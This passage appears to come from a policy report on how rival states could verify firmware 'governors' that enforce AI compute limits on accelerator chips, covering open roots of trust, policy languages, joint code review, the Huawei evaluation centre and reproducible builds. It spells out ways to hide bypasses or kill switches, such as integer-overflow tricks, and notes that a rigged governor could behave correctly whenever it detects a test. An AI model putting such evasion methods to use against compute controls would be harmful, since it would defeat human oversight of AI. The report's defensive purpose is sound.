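Google says that more than 40,000 tests run on the design every night and cover over 90% of it. This is good evidence against ordinary mistakes but much weaker evidence against sabotage, since a test can execute the line that holds a secret trigger without supplying the number that activates it.

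Caliptra is a block of circuitry and firmware that chip makers build into a larger chip, such as a GPU. It gives the chip an identity, records which firmware the chip loads and signs statements about it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) reports that the full version has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. Work on version 2.2 is under way, and CHIPS Alliance (2026), the industry group that hosts the project, describes a joint effort to test more of its blocks individually.

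Caliptra is attractive for a treaty because all four of its founders design AI accelerators, but its governance is less attractive to a rival. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), anyone may contribute, but the four founders settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Any three of these American companies can therefore carry a decision. The licence allows China to copy the code, but China could not block a change to the main version.

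The third project, seL4, is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls a computer's memory and what other programs can access. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code in 2009, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, and later grew to about 12,000 lines of C. Heiser (2026) says in *seL4* that a conventional kernel is typically about a thousand times larger than a kernel of this kind. A team of reviewers could read all of seL4, and its developers have proved mathematically that the C code matches its specification.

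Heiser also warns against relying on size alone. Researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in commercial systems built on small kernels, including QNX and INTEGRITY.

The parties would have to name an exact version of whatever they adopt, preferably by its hash. OpenTitan's main documentation describes a second-generation chip that is still in development, while the documentation for the chip in Chromebooks is on a separate branch. Without a named version, two governments could each audit "OpenTitan" in good faith and read different designs.

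### Splitting a fixed kernel from the changeable policy

The rules of an AI treaty will change, and each change could add a hidden function. If an update can change any part of the program, the parties have to audit the whole program every time. They can avoid this by keeping the policy separate from the governor's fixed core, or kernel, which holds the keys.

In the compute-limit example, each chip had a limit of 4,000,000,000 units of 10^12 operations, and the parties could promise never to set it below 3,000,000,000 or above 5,000,000,000. A kernel could enforce that promise as follows:

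1. The operator submits a job of size n, and the kernel reads the counter, c.
2. If c + n is at most 3,000,000,000, the kernel allows the job without consulting the policy.
3. If c + n is more than 5,000,000,000, the kernel refuses the job without consulting the policy.
4. Otherwise the kernel passes c and n to the policy, which returns "allow" or "refuse".
5. The kernel updates c and sends the answer.

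The auditors can now work out the worst that any future policy could do. A policy that refuses everything leaves the operator 7.5 × 10^25 operations across its 25,000 chips, instead of the agreed 10^26. A policy that allows everything lets the operator reach 1.25 × 10^26. The policy never receives the model's weights or training data, so it cannot leak them. A malicious policy can still do harm, but only within limits that both sides accepted when they signed.

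The operator's half of this guarantee resembles a possible baseline rule that Petrie and colleagues list, under which the governor must irrevocably allow a set of workloads. Petrie and Aarne apply a similar idea to the workloads themselves. Developers could use the accelerator only through a limited set of functions, which would make forbidden workloads either impossible to express or easy to detect.

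The split protects less when the rules need more information. A rule about a model's design, for example, requires giving the policy access to the model's internals. Each answer visible to outsiders might then leak one secret bit, so at one answer a second, a malicious policy could leak a 256-bit encryption key in under five minutes. The parties should therefore give every new policy input the same full audit as a change to the kernel.

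### Languages that limit what a policy can do

A general-purpose programming language would make even a small policy hard to check. A restricted language leaves out the dangerous features. If the language has no loops, a policy runs each instruction at most once. A 200-instruction policy on a processor that executes 100 million instructions a second would finish in about two microseconds, well within a one-millisecond deadline. Without network or storage commands, the policy cannot send data over the network or store it. If its outputs are limited to a fixed set, it cannot produce any other message.

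A simple language also makes it harder for saboteurs to hide a function in the code. If a policy can only add and compare numbers, a kill switch that fires when n is 1,234,567,891 has to be written as some combination of additions and comparisons, and software can search for such combinations.

No existing restricted language was designed for treaties, but three show what such checks can achieve. Cedar is Amazon's language for access rules, eBPF lets users run small programs inside the Linux kernel, and WebAssembly lets web browsers run downloaded code.

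| Language | What its checks guarantee | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Every policy finishes and leads only to "allow" or "deny". A policy that passes validation does not confuse one type of data with another | A calculation can overflow, and the rule that contains it then has no effect |
| eBPF | Every program finishes, stays within its permitted memory and calls only approved functions | An approved function may itself store data or send it over the network |
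| WebAssembly | Every module uses only its own memory and the functions that its host supplies | A module can run for ever unless the host stops it |

Cedar comes closest to what a governor needs, but a careless policy in it could still contain a bypass. Suppose one rule permits every job and another forbids a job when c + n is greater than L. Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits, so a sum too large to fit causes an error, and Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. An operator who declared a large enough n would disable the second rule, and the first would still permit the job. The drafters can avoid this by writing a single rule that permits a job when c + n is at most L, because Cedar denies anything that no rule permits.

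The eBPF failures were worse, because the checker itself was wrong. Linux runs eBPF programs with the kernel's privileges, so safety depends on a verifier that calculates, before a program runs, the range of values each variable could hold. In 2020 and again in 2021, researchers showed that the verifier miscalculated these ranges for some 32-bit operations. A program could pass the check with a variable that the verifier had wrongly calculated to be small, then use it to read and write the kernel's memory. The verifier is now larger than all of seL4, which makes it hard to audit thoroughly.

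WebAssembly's rules were sound, but Wasmtime, a widely used program for running WebAssembly, implemented them incorrectly. In 2023 Wasmtime's developers disclosed that its compiler miscalculated some memory addresses on common Intel and AMD processors, so a module that obeyed every rule of the language could reach memory outside its own.

For a compute limit, the parties could use a much smaller language than any of these, with a checker short enough to read in a day. But the eBPF and Wasmtime flaws suggest that the kernel's safety shouldn't depend on the checker alone. The hardware should also confine the policy, so that a policy the checker wrongly accepts still can't reach the signing key.

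### Listing what each component can reach

CHERIoT, an open platform for small embedded processors, combines this kind of confinement with an audit. Programmers divide the firmware into compartments. Code in one compartment can use a piece of memory or a device only if it holds a capability for it, a token that software cannot forge and that the processor checks on every use. The linker, which joins the compiled pieces into one firmware image, also writes a report of everything each compartment can access.

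CHERIoT's *Why the alleged ESP32 backdoor couldn't happen here* illustrates the benefit with a real security scare. Researchers had found undocumented commands in the Bluetooth drivers of the ESP32, a common microcontroller. The commands could read and write any memory on the device, and the manufacturer supplied the drivers only as binaries. CHERIoT's developers think the news coverage exaggerated the danger, since an attack probably required physical access, but they use the case to show what a malicious driver could do on their platform.

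Their example is the compartment that holds the network driver. The linker's report shows that it can use only the network device and its interrupt, some standard library functions, a small allowance of memory, the scheduler and a few functions that pass packets to other compartments. Even if the driver contains a backdoor, it can't overwrite the firmware or read another compartment's secrets, because it holds no capability for either.

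An auditor could write rules for a governor in the same form, so that only the signing compartment may reach the private key, only the kernel may change c, and the policy may not call any function that sends data. A program can check the linker's report for each new firmware version against these rules. The accelerator's manufacturer could supply a closed driver for reading the chip's operation counts. CHERIoT describes a signing process that approves a firmware image only if code with a specific hash is the only code that can access a particular device, and only if that code can access nothing beyond what the rules permit. The parties could use this process to freeze the closed driver while they update everything else.

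The list limits what a component can touch but not how it uses its access. The closed driver could report half the true number of operations, and its entry would look the same. A policy that refuses every job would also have a perfect entry. CHERIoT acknowledges this limit in its own example, where the compartment with the network driver can always drop packets. The audit is therefore strong against data collection and weak against bypasses and kill switches. It is also valid only if the trusted base is correct, which includes the linker, the processor and the code that hands out capabilities at start-up.

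### What publication does not prove

CHERIoT's developers encourage open source but warn that reading code is a weak defence against sabotage. They argue that hiding a malicious flaw is much easier than finding one, and cite the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers competed to write innocent-looking code that did something malicious.

Caliptra shows how much can go unnoticed even without sabotage. Its developers publish the code, the tests and the test results, and Bryankel says that independent firms use mathematical methods to verify the design. The 2023 audit found 26 vulnerabilities, all of which the developers fixed before the report came out. The most serious let a malicious chip interfere while Caliptra checked new firmware, so that Caliptra verified a clean copy and then loaded a different one.

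Three years later, a flaw of the same kind turned up in another part of the start-up code. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), Caliptra versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 accepted a memory address for new firmware during an update without checking that the address was in the protected area. An attacker who controlled another processor on the chip could supply an address in unprotected memory, wait for Caliptra to verify the firmware there, and alter it before Caliptra loaded it. Caliptra would still report the hash of the firmware it had verified, so the chip's signed statements would not reveal the attack.

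The Caliptra project rated the flaw medium severity, partly because the attacker must already have compromised that other processor. That requirement is less reassuring under a treaty, where the most likely attacker is the operator, who owns the chip and can work on it for months.

The flaw was also in permanent memory, which manufacturers can't rewrite in chips they have already built. This is a serious problem for a fixed kernel, because storing it permanently prevents malicious updates but also prevents repairs. The parties could instead keep the kernel in rewritable memory and require every party's signature to replace it, while a smaller quorum approves ordinary policy updates. They could then repair the kernel, but any one party could block the repair.

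Open code may also come without the documents an auditor needs. Kisliakov and colleagues had to check part of Caliptra against an outdated specification because only members of the standards body could see the current draft.

Publication lets outsiders repeat one another's work. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, attacked real OpenTitan chips with lasers and electromagnetic pulses and measured what the chips leaked. The public summary doesn't list the weaknesses found, and the institute worked with Google and lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains the design. But the tests are open source, so a rival state could run them on chips it had bought. AI may reduce the work such checks take. *Mjolnir* (2026) uses AI agents to find and reproduce vulnerabilities in the firmware and hardware code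 of roots of trust.

### Adopting an existing design or writing a new one

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology. They are wary of using ordinary commercial designs for the permanent standard, because manufacturers rush their chips to market, build them to withstand attackers weaker than a hostile state, and tie their security features to other proprietary parts. Buyers can rarely judge how secure the chips are. Open projects run by non-profits avoid most of these problems, and governments could easily add to their limited budgets.

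Very suspicious states might insist on a new joint design, which would let the parties plan for the right attacker from the start. Aarne and Petrie think this matters most for the tamper-proof enclosure, because physical security is a less established science and is hard to verify afterwards. They think checking an existing design is better suited to firmware, software and the chip's logical design.

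The record of the open projects supports that division. OpenTitan took seven years to reach a product, and Caliptra still had serious flaws after outside experts examined it. A joint team starting from scratch would probably make similar mistakes and have fewer people looking for them. Its members would also have to trust one another to write the code in good faith. Rival blocs could each build a governor and compare the answers, but they would still need a shared specification.

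None of these projects includes the kernel, the policy language or the code that counts operations, so the parties will have to write those parts themselves. It makes sense to write them jointly and to take the start-up code and cryptography from a named version of an open design.

Once they copy that version, though, they stop receiving the original project's fixes automatically. If they had copied Caliptra 2.1.0, their governors would have kept the start-up flaw until both states approved a fix, and an operator that had learned to exploit the flaw would have had a reason to ask for more time to review the patch.

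## Code review by rival parties

Publishing the reference implementation lets both states read it, but they also need a way to handle what their reviewers find. If each audits alone, one may approve a version that the other rejects, or keep a flaw secret for its own use. A joint review should end with a single version that both have examined and accepted.

### How a joint review could run

No two rival states have publicly reviewed a governor's code together, so this procedure is only a sketch. The job is easier than most inspections in one respect, because a governor's source code contains no model weights or military data and both teams can see all of it. This avoids a trade-off that *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes in some AI agreements, where a state fears that revealing enough to prove its compliance will make it less secure.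 Both teams should also get the test programs and the scripts that build the binary, because a saboteur could hide something there too.

Each team would review the code on its own computers, in its own country, after both teams had confirmed that their copies had the same hash. A reviewer using a rival's machine couldn't be sure that the screen showed the true file, and the rival could see which passages the reviewer spent the most time on. Closed components are harder to review this way. If the governor needs a chip maker's private driver to read operation counts, the chip maker would probably insist that reviewers read the driver's code in a guarded room. Harack and colleagues suggest that states build and jointly verify a data centre for computations that have to stay private. It could also house the machines for reading closed code.

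The teams could agree on a common set of open tools, so that each can repeat the other's results, and also use private tools of their own. A saboteur can test a planted flaw against every open tool before submitting the code, so the private tools may catch flaws that the open ones miss.

Each finding needs a record that the other team can check for itself. Suppose a reviewer notices that the governor from the compute-limit example stores its counter, c, the job size, n, and their sum as 32-bit numbers, which cannot exceed 4,294,967,295. The code looks right because the limit, L, is 4,000,000,000, which fits. But if c is 3,999,999,990 and the operator submits a job of size 300,000,000, the sum is too large. The processor keeps only its lowest 32 bits, which equal 5,032,694. That is below L, so the governor allows the job. It then stores the wrong sum in c, and the operator gets almost its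 whole allowance back.

The reviewer would record the version's hash, the line of code, the values of c and n, the answer the specification requires and the answer the program gave. The rival's team can run the same case and see the same result. Nobody has to decide whether the programmer introduced the flaw on purpose. The program can be repaired by checking whether n is at most L − c, because that subtraction never overflows.

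Both teams would then sign an outcome, which could be a repair, a change to the specification or a rejection with written reasons. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, neither team can later remove an entry without the other noticing. A repair needs its own review because it is new code written in a hurry.

A state could also use the review to stall, by filing hundreds of vague suspicions against a policy it dislikes. The parties could agree that a finding with a working demonstration blocks the release until the flaw is fixed. For a suspicion without a demonstration, the team that wrote the suspect code would have a fixed time to justify the code or replace it with something plainer.

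A rule against unexplained constants applies Aarne and Petrie's proposal that designers justify each choice. They mention DES, an American encryption standard of the 1970s that people suspected the NSA of weakening. DES used tables of constants that its designers did not fully explain. In the 1990s one of those designers, Don Coppersmith of IBM, revealed that they had chosen the tables to resist an attack that academics had not yet discovered, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. The cipher's short key was a real weakness, but the tables made it stronger, which outsiders could not have known at the time. The rule would therefore reject some harmless constants, but these are easy to replace.

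### The Huawei centre in Britain

The closest precedent with a detailed public record is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. British telephone companies were buying equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and the government saw a risk in relying on it. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored their security clearances and approved their programme of work.

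According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. All needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, which typically took six months. One recruit failed the vetting that year and had to leave. British officials approved the building's security, and Huawei's headquarters separately approved the building to hold all of the company's source code. Huawei had 30 days to deliver any source code the centre requested and 12 weeks to deliver hardware.

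The Oversight Board has supervised the centre since 2014. The head of the NCSC chairs it, and a senior Huawei executive is the deputy chair. Under its terms of reference, printed in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, members should work by consensus, but GCHQ has the final decision. Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering and found mostly small problems, such as late deliveries. In 2020, the hardware for six of the centre's nine requests arrived late.

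A treaty could copy much of Britain's arrangement with Huawei, including the shared premises, the delivery deadlines and the outside auditor. It couldn't give one side the final decision, as that arrangement did, because Britain was a customer that could stop buying, and neither party to a treaty would let the other overrule it. The reviewers' freedom to choose what they examine would also need protection. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that a contractual matter in 2020 had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed, and insisted that this should not happen again.

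In 2018 the reviewers completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, many of them elementary, such as default passwords. One version of a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. A later release, which Huawei had intended as an improvement, still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

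Huawei's own rules required programmers to copy data with functions that check whether the data will fit. Reviewers found that the source code in places called a function with "safe" in its name, but an instruction elsewhere made the compiler substitute an older function without that check. Anyone reading the main program would have seen the safe version. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice".

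Even so, the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. That judgement matters more for relations with Huawei than for security, since the NCSC also said that a range of attackers could exploit the defects. The reviewers showed that they could find a lot of careless code. The reports mention no deliberate backdoor, and they can't show whether the centre would have found a carefully hidden one.

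In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment that an attacker could reach from the customer's side. Huawei patched them within the agreed time but, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), the patch added a command that switched off other protective checks.

### Reviewed source and shipped binaries

For years, the centre inspected source code without knowing whether British networks were running it. In 2011, HCSEC first tried to match the source code to the software on the networks. It failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been selecting only the parts of the source code that covered the features British companies had bought. Huawei agreed in December 2016 to provide all of it. When the full code arrived in 2017, every new package contained more code than the old one.

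Even with the complete source code, HCSEC couldn't reproduce Huawei's binaries. Huawei's build machines held leftovers from earlier jobs, and some of its compilers could give different results from the same input. HCSEC had described many of these faults in a 2016 report, which Huawei rejected at the time. The HCSEC Oversight Board said in its 2018 report that, after a great deal of work, Huawei and HCSEC had made one of four products build repeatably. No British operator could install that version at the time, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

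| Year of work | Product evaluations | Source matched to binaries | The Board's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One pilot product out of four | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Checks on the other pilot products unfinished | Limited assurance, with no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight product builds | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | Eight product builds | No overall improvement in quality, but better assurance expected under a new law |

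Even the eight matches in 2019 came from a special project for Britain, not from Huawei's ordinary build process, so the NCSC had no confidence that they would continue. The centre also had to examine five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. Huawei said that these came from a global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of it, so British reviewers couldn't benefit from anyone else's analysis. Two states would avoid this duplicated work if they agreed on one version of a governor, identified by its hash.

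The HCSEC Oversight Board's conclusions changed more than the facts did. Its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that HCSEC had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated, although the Board already knew that Huawei had been sending only part of its source code. From 2018 the Board offered only limited assurance, mainly because it couldn't trace the code HCSEC had examined to the equipment in use, and because Huawei's engineering was so poor that fixing individual flaws gave little confidence in the next release. The Board added that proving the binary matches the source doesn't show whether the code is secure.

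Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) took a more favourable view, arguing that finding the problems showed the arrangement was working properly. The Board had used almost the same words, and both had a point, because Britain knew far more about Huawei's faults than it would have without the centre.

Politics reduced the centre's role more than any of its findings did. The trade restrictions that the United States placed on Huawei's British subsidiary in 2019 also covered HCSEC, which delayed some of its tools and equipment. Huawei began replacing American components, so the reviewers had new hardware to analyse. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products, because it feared that further American rules would prevent it and HCSEC from providing enough assurance about them. A treaty's review body should not belong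 to a company that one party might sanction, and it needs a guaranteed supply of tools.

### Transparency centres

Some companies let foreign governments read their code without giving them a standing team like HCSEC's. Microsoft has shared source code with governments since 2003 and later opened transparency centres in several countries, including China. Visiting officials can inspect the code of products such as Windows under Microsoft's supervision, but they cannot take it home. A short visit can answer a narrow question about one component of a program with tens of millions of lines, but it can't rule out a hidden function elsewhere in the code.

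Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, went further after American officials accused it of exposing users to Russian intelligence. Since 2018 it has invited governments and business customers to examine its source code, updates and detection rules, first in Zurich and then elsewhere. Visitors can also rebuild the software from source and compare it with the version Kaspersky distributes, the step that caused Huawei so much trouble.

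The United States banned the sale of Kaspersky's software in 2024, although the company let outsiders review its source code. The Commerce Department's main concern was that the Russian government could compel the company to misuse its access to customers' computers. Reviewing the current code could not rule out a harmful update later, and a governor's updates raise the same problem.

### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

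Arms-control engineers dealt with a similar pair of fears long before anyone proposed an AI governor. Suppose a state says that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, and an inspector wants to confirm it. Plutonium emits gamma rays and neutrons that a detector outside the container can pick up. The gamma-ray energies show which isotopes are present, but a full measurement could also reveal the weapon's design. The owner won't allow that, and neither side wants to spread weapon designs to states that lack them.

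The engineers responded with an information barrier, equipment and procedures that stand between the detector and the inspector. A computer inside it compares the measurement with agreed thresholds and shows the inspector only a green or red light. A governor does something similar when it reports only whether the operator kept within the limit.

The equipment has to satisfy both sides. Certification is how the host, the state that owns the warhead, makes sure that the device is safe and leaks nothing. Authentication is how the inspector makes sure that the lamp shows the true result for the object in the container. For a governor, the operator is the host and needs certification, while the counterpart is the inspector and needs authentication. Certification in this sense is unrelated to the certificates that a governor signs.

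Whoever supplies the device could rig it. The inspector also can't examine the device properly after it has measured a real warhead, because its memory may still hold secrets and the host will not let it leave. One solution is to build ten identical units and let the inspector choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one unit, there is a 10% chance that the inspector picks it for the measurement. If the host has rigged more than one, at least one goes home with the inspector. This works only if the inspector recognises a rigged unit when dismantling it, which is hard with modern electronics, so some researchers have proposed using vintage processors.

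The Trilateral Initiative tried to put such equipment into use. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on ways for the agency to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning secrets. They chose to check simple attributes, such as whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium's mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether its mass was above a threshold. Engineers built prototypes that gave yes-or-no answers. Russian and American laboratories later continued the work and demonstrated a system at Sarov, Russia, in 2009, but the governments never adopted the inspection scheme.

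The prototypes showed that equipment could display the result of a secret measurement using only a few lamps. It was harder to convince an inspector that equipment built and kept in the host's country had not been rigged. Designers could include an open mode, in which the device displays its full readings for a harmless test source. But a rigged device could work correctly in open mode and give false results in secure mode, just as a rigged governor could work correctly whenever it detected a test.

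Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007, partly to find out whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify disarmament. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they reversed roles, with the Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and the British playing the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. They also designed an information barrier together, keeping it as simple as they could.

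Since both teams knew the whole design, neither had to accept a device from the other without knowing how it worked. They still had to check each finished unit and guard it between uses, because a sound design doesn't prevent someone from altering one copy. This is harder with a governor, which would sit in the operator's data centre for years and receive updates, while a warhead detector does its work in one supervised visit. Jointly designing something small is the practice that carries over most easily to governors.

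### How well reviewers find planted faults

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest tested how easily a programmer could cheat in software for warhead inspection equipment. Scott Craver of Binghamton University ran the contest, with help that year from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Entrants wrote a short C routine that compared the radiation measured from a warhead with a reference and reported whether they matched. The routine had to look correct but, in certain circumstances, accept a warhead that lacked the nuclear material. The best entries contained faults that would pass for honest mistakes even after someone found them.

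Linus Åkesson won with a trick in which one type name meant 64-bit numbers in one file of his program and 32-bit numbers in another. When the first file passed its measurements to the second, the second read each 64-bit number as two 32-bit numbers, which skewed the comparison in the cheater's favour. The compiler gave no warning because it processed the files separately.

Each file looked reasonable alone, so reviewers or a pair of states could easily have missed the fault if they had divided the program by file. A language that checks types across the whole program would have rejected the code. The contest shows that a short inspection routine can hide a bypass, but it gives no detection rate, because the judges knew that every entry contained a fault.

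AI systems have recently made it possible to measure how well reviewers detect backdoors, at least when the reviewers are machines. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in compiled programs and asked AI agents to find them without the source code. The agents used tools such as Ghidra, which the NSA developed to translate machine instructions into human-readable code. When the benchmark launched in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, at 49%. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, which presents the benchmark's 33 tasks and 26 models, reports a 37% detection rate for Claude Opus 4.5.

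False alarms matter as much as missed backdoors, because a tool that flagged every program would catch every backdoor without helping reviewers identify which programs had one. In Quesma's *lighttpd backdoor detect negative2*, the agents examined a clean copy of lighttpd, a small web server, and at least 16 model configurations passed every time. But a tool that never reported a backdoor would also pass, and one clean program is too small a sample to give a false-alarm rate for a governor's firmware.

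The benchmark probably overstates how well the models would audit a hostile state's code. In Brian Lovin's copy of a Hacker News discussion, one of the benchmark's makers called the tasks "entry level". Another participant objected that nobody had disguised the backdoors, and guessed that the success rate would fall to zero if the attacker hid names and scrambled text inside the binary, as any competent one would. Stronger models have also come out since February, so the 49% is weak evidence of what the best systems can do now.

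AI agents have found it much harder to detect a flaw without a hint than to exploit or patch one they are given. A Stanford report by Menders gives results from spring 2025 on real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The best agents detected 5% of them. When given a specific flaw, one agent exploited it in 67.5% of cases, and another patched it in 90%. These flaws were accidental and the models are now far out of date, but a treaty reviewer also has to search without a hint.

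Human investigators have found a planted kill switch in a binary. Michał Kowalczyk, who helped to create the benchmark, was in a group that examined Polish trains that had mysteriously stopped working after independent repair shops serviced them. In 2023 the group reported that the firmware immobilised trains that had stood for some time at certain competitors' workshops. The manufacturer, Newag, denied responsibility. The group began its search after trains had already stopped, whereas a state auditing a governor would have to find this kind of code before it activated.

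Two review teams can estimate how many flaws they have both missed by comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, so about 5 remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. A saboteur would choose a flaw that both teams would overlook, so the true number could be higher if there are planted flaws.

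A review could measure its own performance more directly if a neutral group planted faults in some copies of the code and left others clean. The teams would not know which were which, so their results would give both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. These rates would also help readers interpret the number of findings, which is hard to interpret alone. For example, HCSEC reported many more problems in 2019 than in 2018, but the NCSC attributed the increase mainly to better reviewers and some badly written components, and did not conclude that Huawei's products had got worse.

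### Public review and the flaws that states keep

Outsiders could review the code alongside the two government teams. Independent cryptographers, including the two Microsoft researchers who exposed the possible backdoor in Dual EC, have caught problems that official reviewers missed or allowed. If the governor's code is public, researchers in third countries can examine it too, and a state that distrusts both parties' experts can hire its own. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, would encourage them to review dull but important code. The parties could fund it jointly and pay the most for a demonstrated bypass, kill switch or leak.

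Outside researchers would need a way to report a flaw to both states at the same time. HCSEC followed a similar rule, sending its findings simultaneously to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei. If only one state received a report, it could exploit the flaw before the other repaired it. If a researcher published the flaw first, any operator could exploit it before the patch arrived.

The main objection is that a state may keep the flaws it finds secret. An operator that discovers a bypass and a counterpart that discovers a kill switch both have an obvious reason to stay silent. Even under Britain's cooperative arrangement, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details of a nationally significant flaw until Britain had assessed and reduced the risk, and the HCSEC Oversight Board says this happened in 2019. Britain did it to protect itself, but a state that wanted to attack would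 also benefit from such a delay.

A secret flaw can also last for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) examined more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers. The exploits remained usable for almost seven years on average, and outsiders publicly disclosed only about 6% of the flaws in a typical stockpile within a year. AI tools developed since then have probably shortened those lifetimes, but a flaw in a governor's permanent memory could last as long as the chips do.

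No inspector can check whether an intelligence agency is keeping a flaw to itself, so a promise to disclose everything would be hard to enforce. If both states run the same governor, however, each has some incentive to disclose, because a state that hides a bypass leaves its rival free to find and use it, and a state that hides a kill switch leaves its own data centres exposed. This incentive is weaker for a state with far fewer governed chips than its rival, since it has less to lose if both know about the kill switch.

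## Reproducible builds and trust in the compiler

Even if both teams sign the same version of the governor's source code after the joint review, the chips will run a compiled binary that neither team has read. If one state's engineers compile the source, the other state has only their word that the binary came from the approved code. A kill switch that refuses a job of exactly 1,234,567,891 units would add a few dozen bytes to the binary and leave no trace in the source. Reviewers could search the binary, but even the best AI agents in the planted-backdoor tests missed about half of the backdoors.

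Repeating the build is easier. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the files bit for bit. Each state can then compile the approved source itself and compare its binary with the one meant for the chips. Huawei's builds mostly lacked this property, so the British centre couldn't connect the code it reviewed to the equipment in use.

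### Building the same file twice

Two honest engineers who compile the same source usually get slightly different files. Many build tools write the time into their output, or the name of the folder where the engineer kept the code. Levsen's slide of common causes repeats the word "timestamps" six times, then lists build paths and "all the rest", and adds that there might be backdoors somewhere in there. That is the trouble with tolerating small differences, since a saboteur could hide a real change among them. The parties would have to remove every difference, roughly as follows:

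1. They agree on the source by its hash, including the build scripts and every library that the governor uses.
2. They agree on the tools in the same way. A newer compiler may choose different instructions for the same source, all of them correct.
3. They fix the environment. The build runs in an isolated set of files and settings, with no network connection and the same time zone, language and compiler options.
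4. They remove what still varies. Tools that record a date use the date of the last source change instead of the clock. The compiler replaces folder names with a neutral one, and the scripts sort every list of files, because disks don't all list files in the same order.
5. Each state builds the binary on its own machines, in its own country.
6. They compare the SHA-256 hashes of their binaries.

If the hashes don't match, engineers can use diffoscope, an open-source tool that unpacks two files and shows where they differ. If the difference is a stray date, the build scripts need fixing, but an instruction that appears in only one state's binary needs to be explained.

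This check suits rivals unusually well because neither state has to use the other's machines or believe the other's report. If one state copied its rival's hash without building anything, it would undermine only its own assurance, because the rival relies on its own build.

Copying would matter to a third country that had no build team and relied on the published results, so it would want several independent builders. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, describes a demonstration in which a Debian computer installs a package only if enough independent rebuilders have signed a statement that they reproduced it. It also describes DevGuard, a German software project that builds its files both on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and on a platform hosted by the German government, then compares the hashes. Two rival states could compare their builds in much the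 same way, though with less goodwill between them.

### Adding signatures afterwards

Secure boot accepts only signed firmware, and only the key holders can make the signatures, so no outsider's build can match the finished image. The usual solution is to build and compare the unsigned image first. Each state signs the unsigned image's hash only after its own build has matched, and a separate step attaches the signatures in a fixed place at the end of the file.

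Anyone can check the finished image by removing the signatures, hashing the rest and comparing the hash with that of their own build. F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, instead copies the developer's signature onto its own build and checks that the signature is still valid.

Because the comparison skips the signature field, the field should have a fixed length and format, and the start-up code should use it only to check signatures. Otherwise a key holder could store instructions there that no reviewer has seen.

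The parties should also compare the delivered file. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal, so a match at the developer's end doesn't guarantee that the customer's copy will match.

### How often rebuilds match

In May 2026 Paul Gevers of Debian's release team announced a stricter rule for Debian, a Linux system that volunteers maintain. Debian "must ship reproducible packages", he wrote in *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026). Its software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing packages that stop being reproducible, from entering the next release. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, Gevers (2026) added in a follow-up message. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now. Levsen regards reaching 100% reproducibility as a political decision rather than a technical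 one.

Debian rebuilds each package in the environment it recorded for the original build and compares the result with the published file. A second test varies the build conditions to expose hidden dependencies. Gevers says the first test is the one that matters to users, because it checks the files they install. It would matter most to treaty parties too, since they would fix the environment in advance.

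Results for other software vary widely. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study by Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases in Python's public package library. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. Nix is a large collection of Linux packages whose build recipes fix every input exactly.

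| Software | Identical when rebuilt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, standard PC version | 97.2% | Levsen |
| Debian's current release, standard PC version | 95.6% | Levsen |
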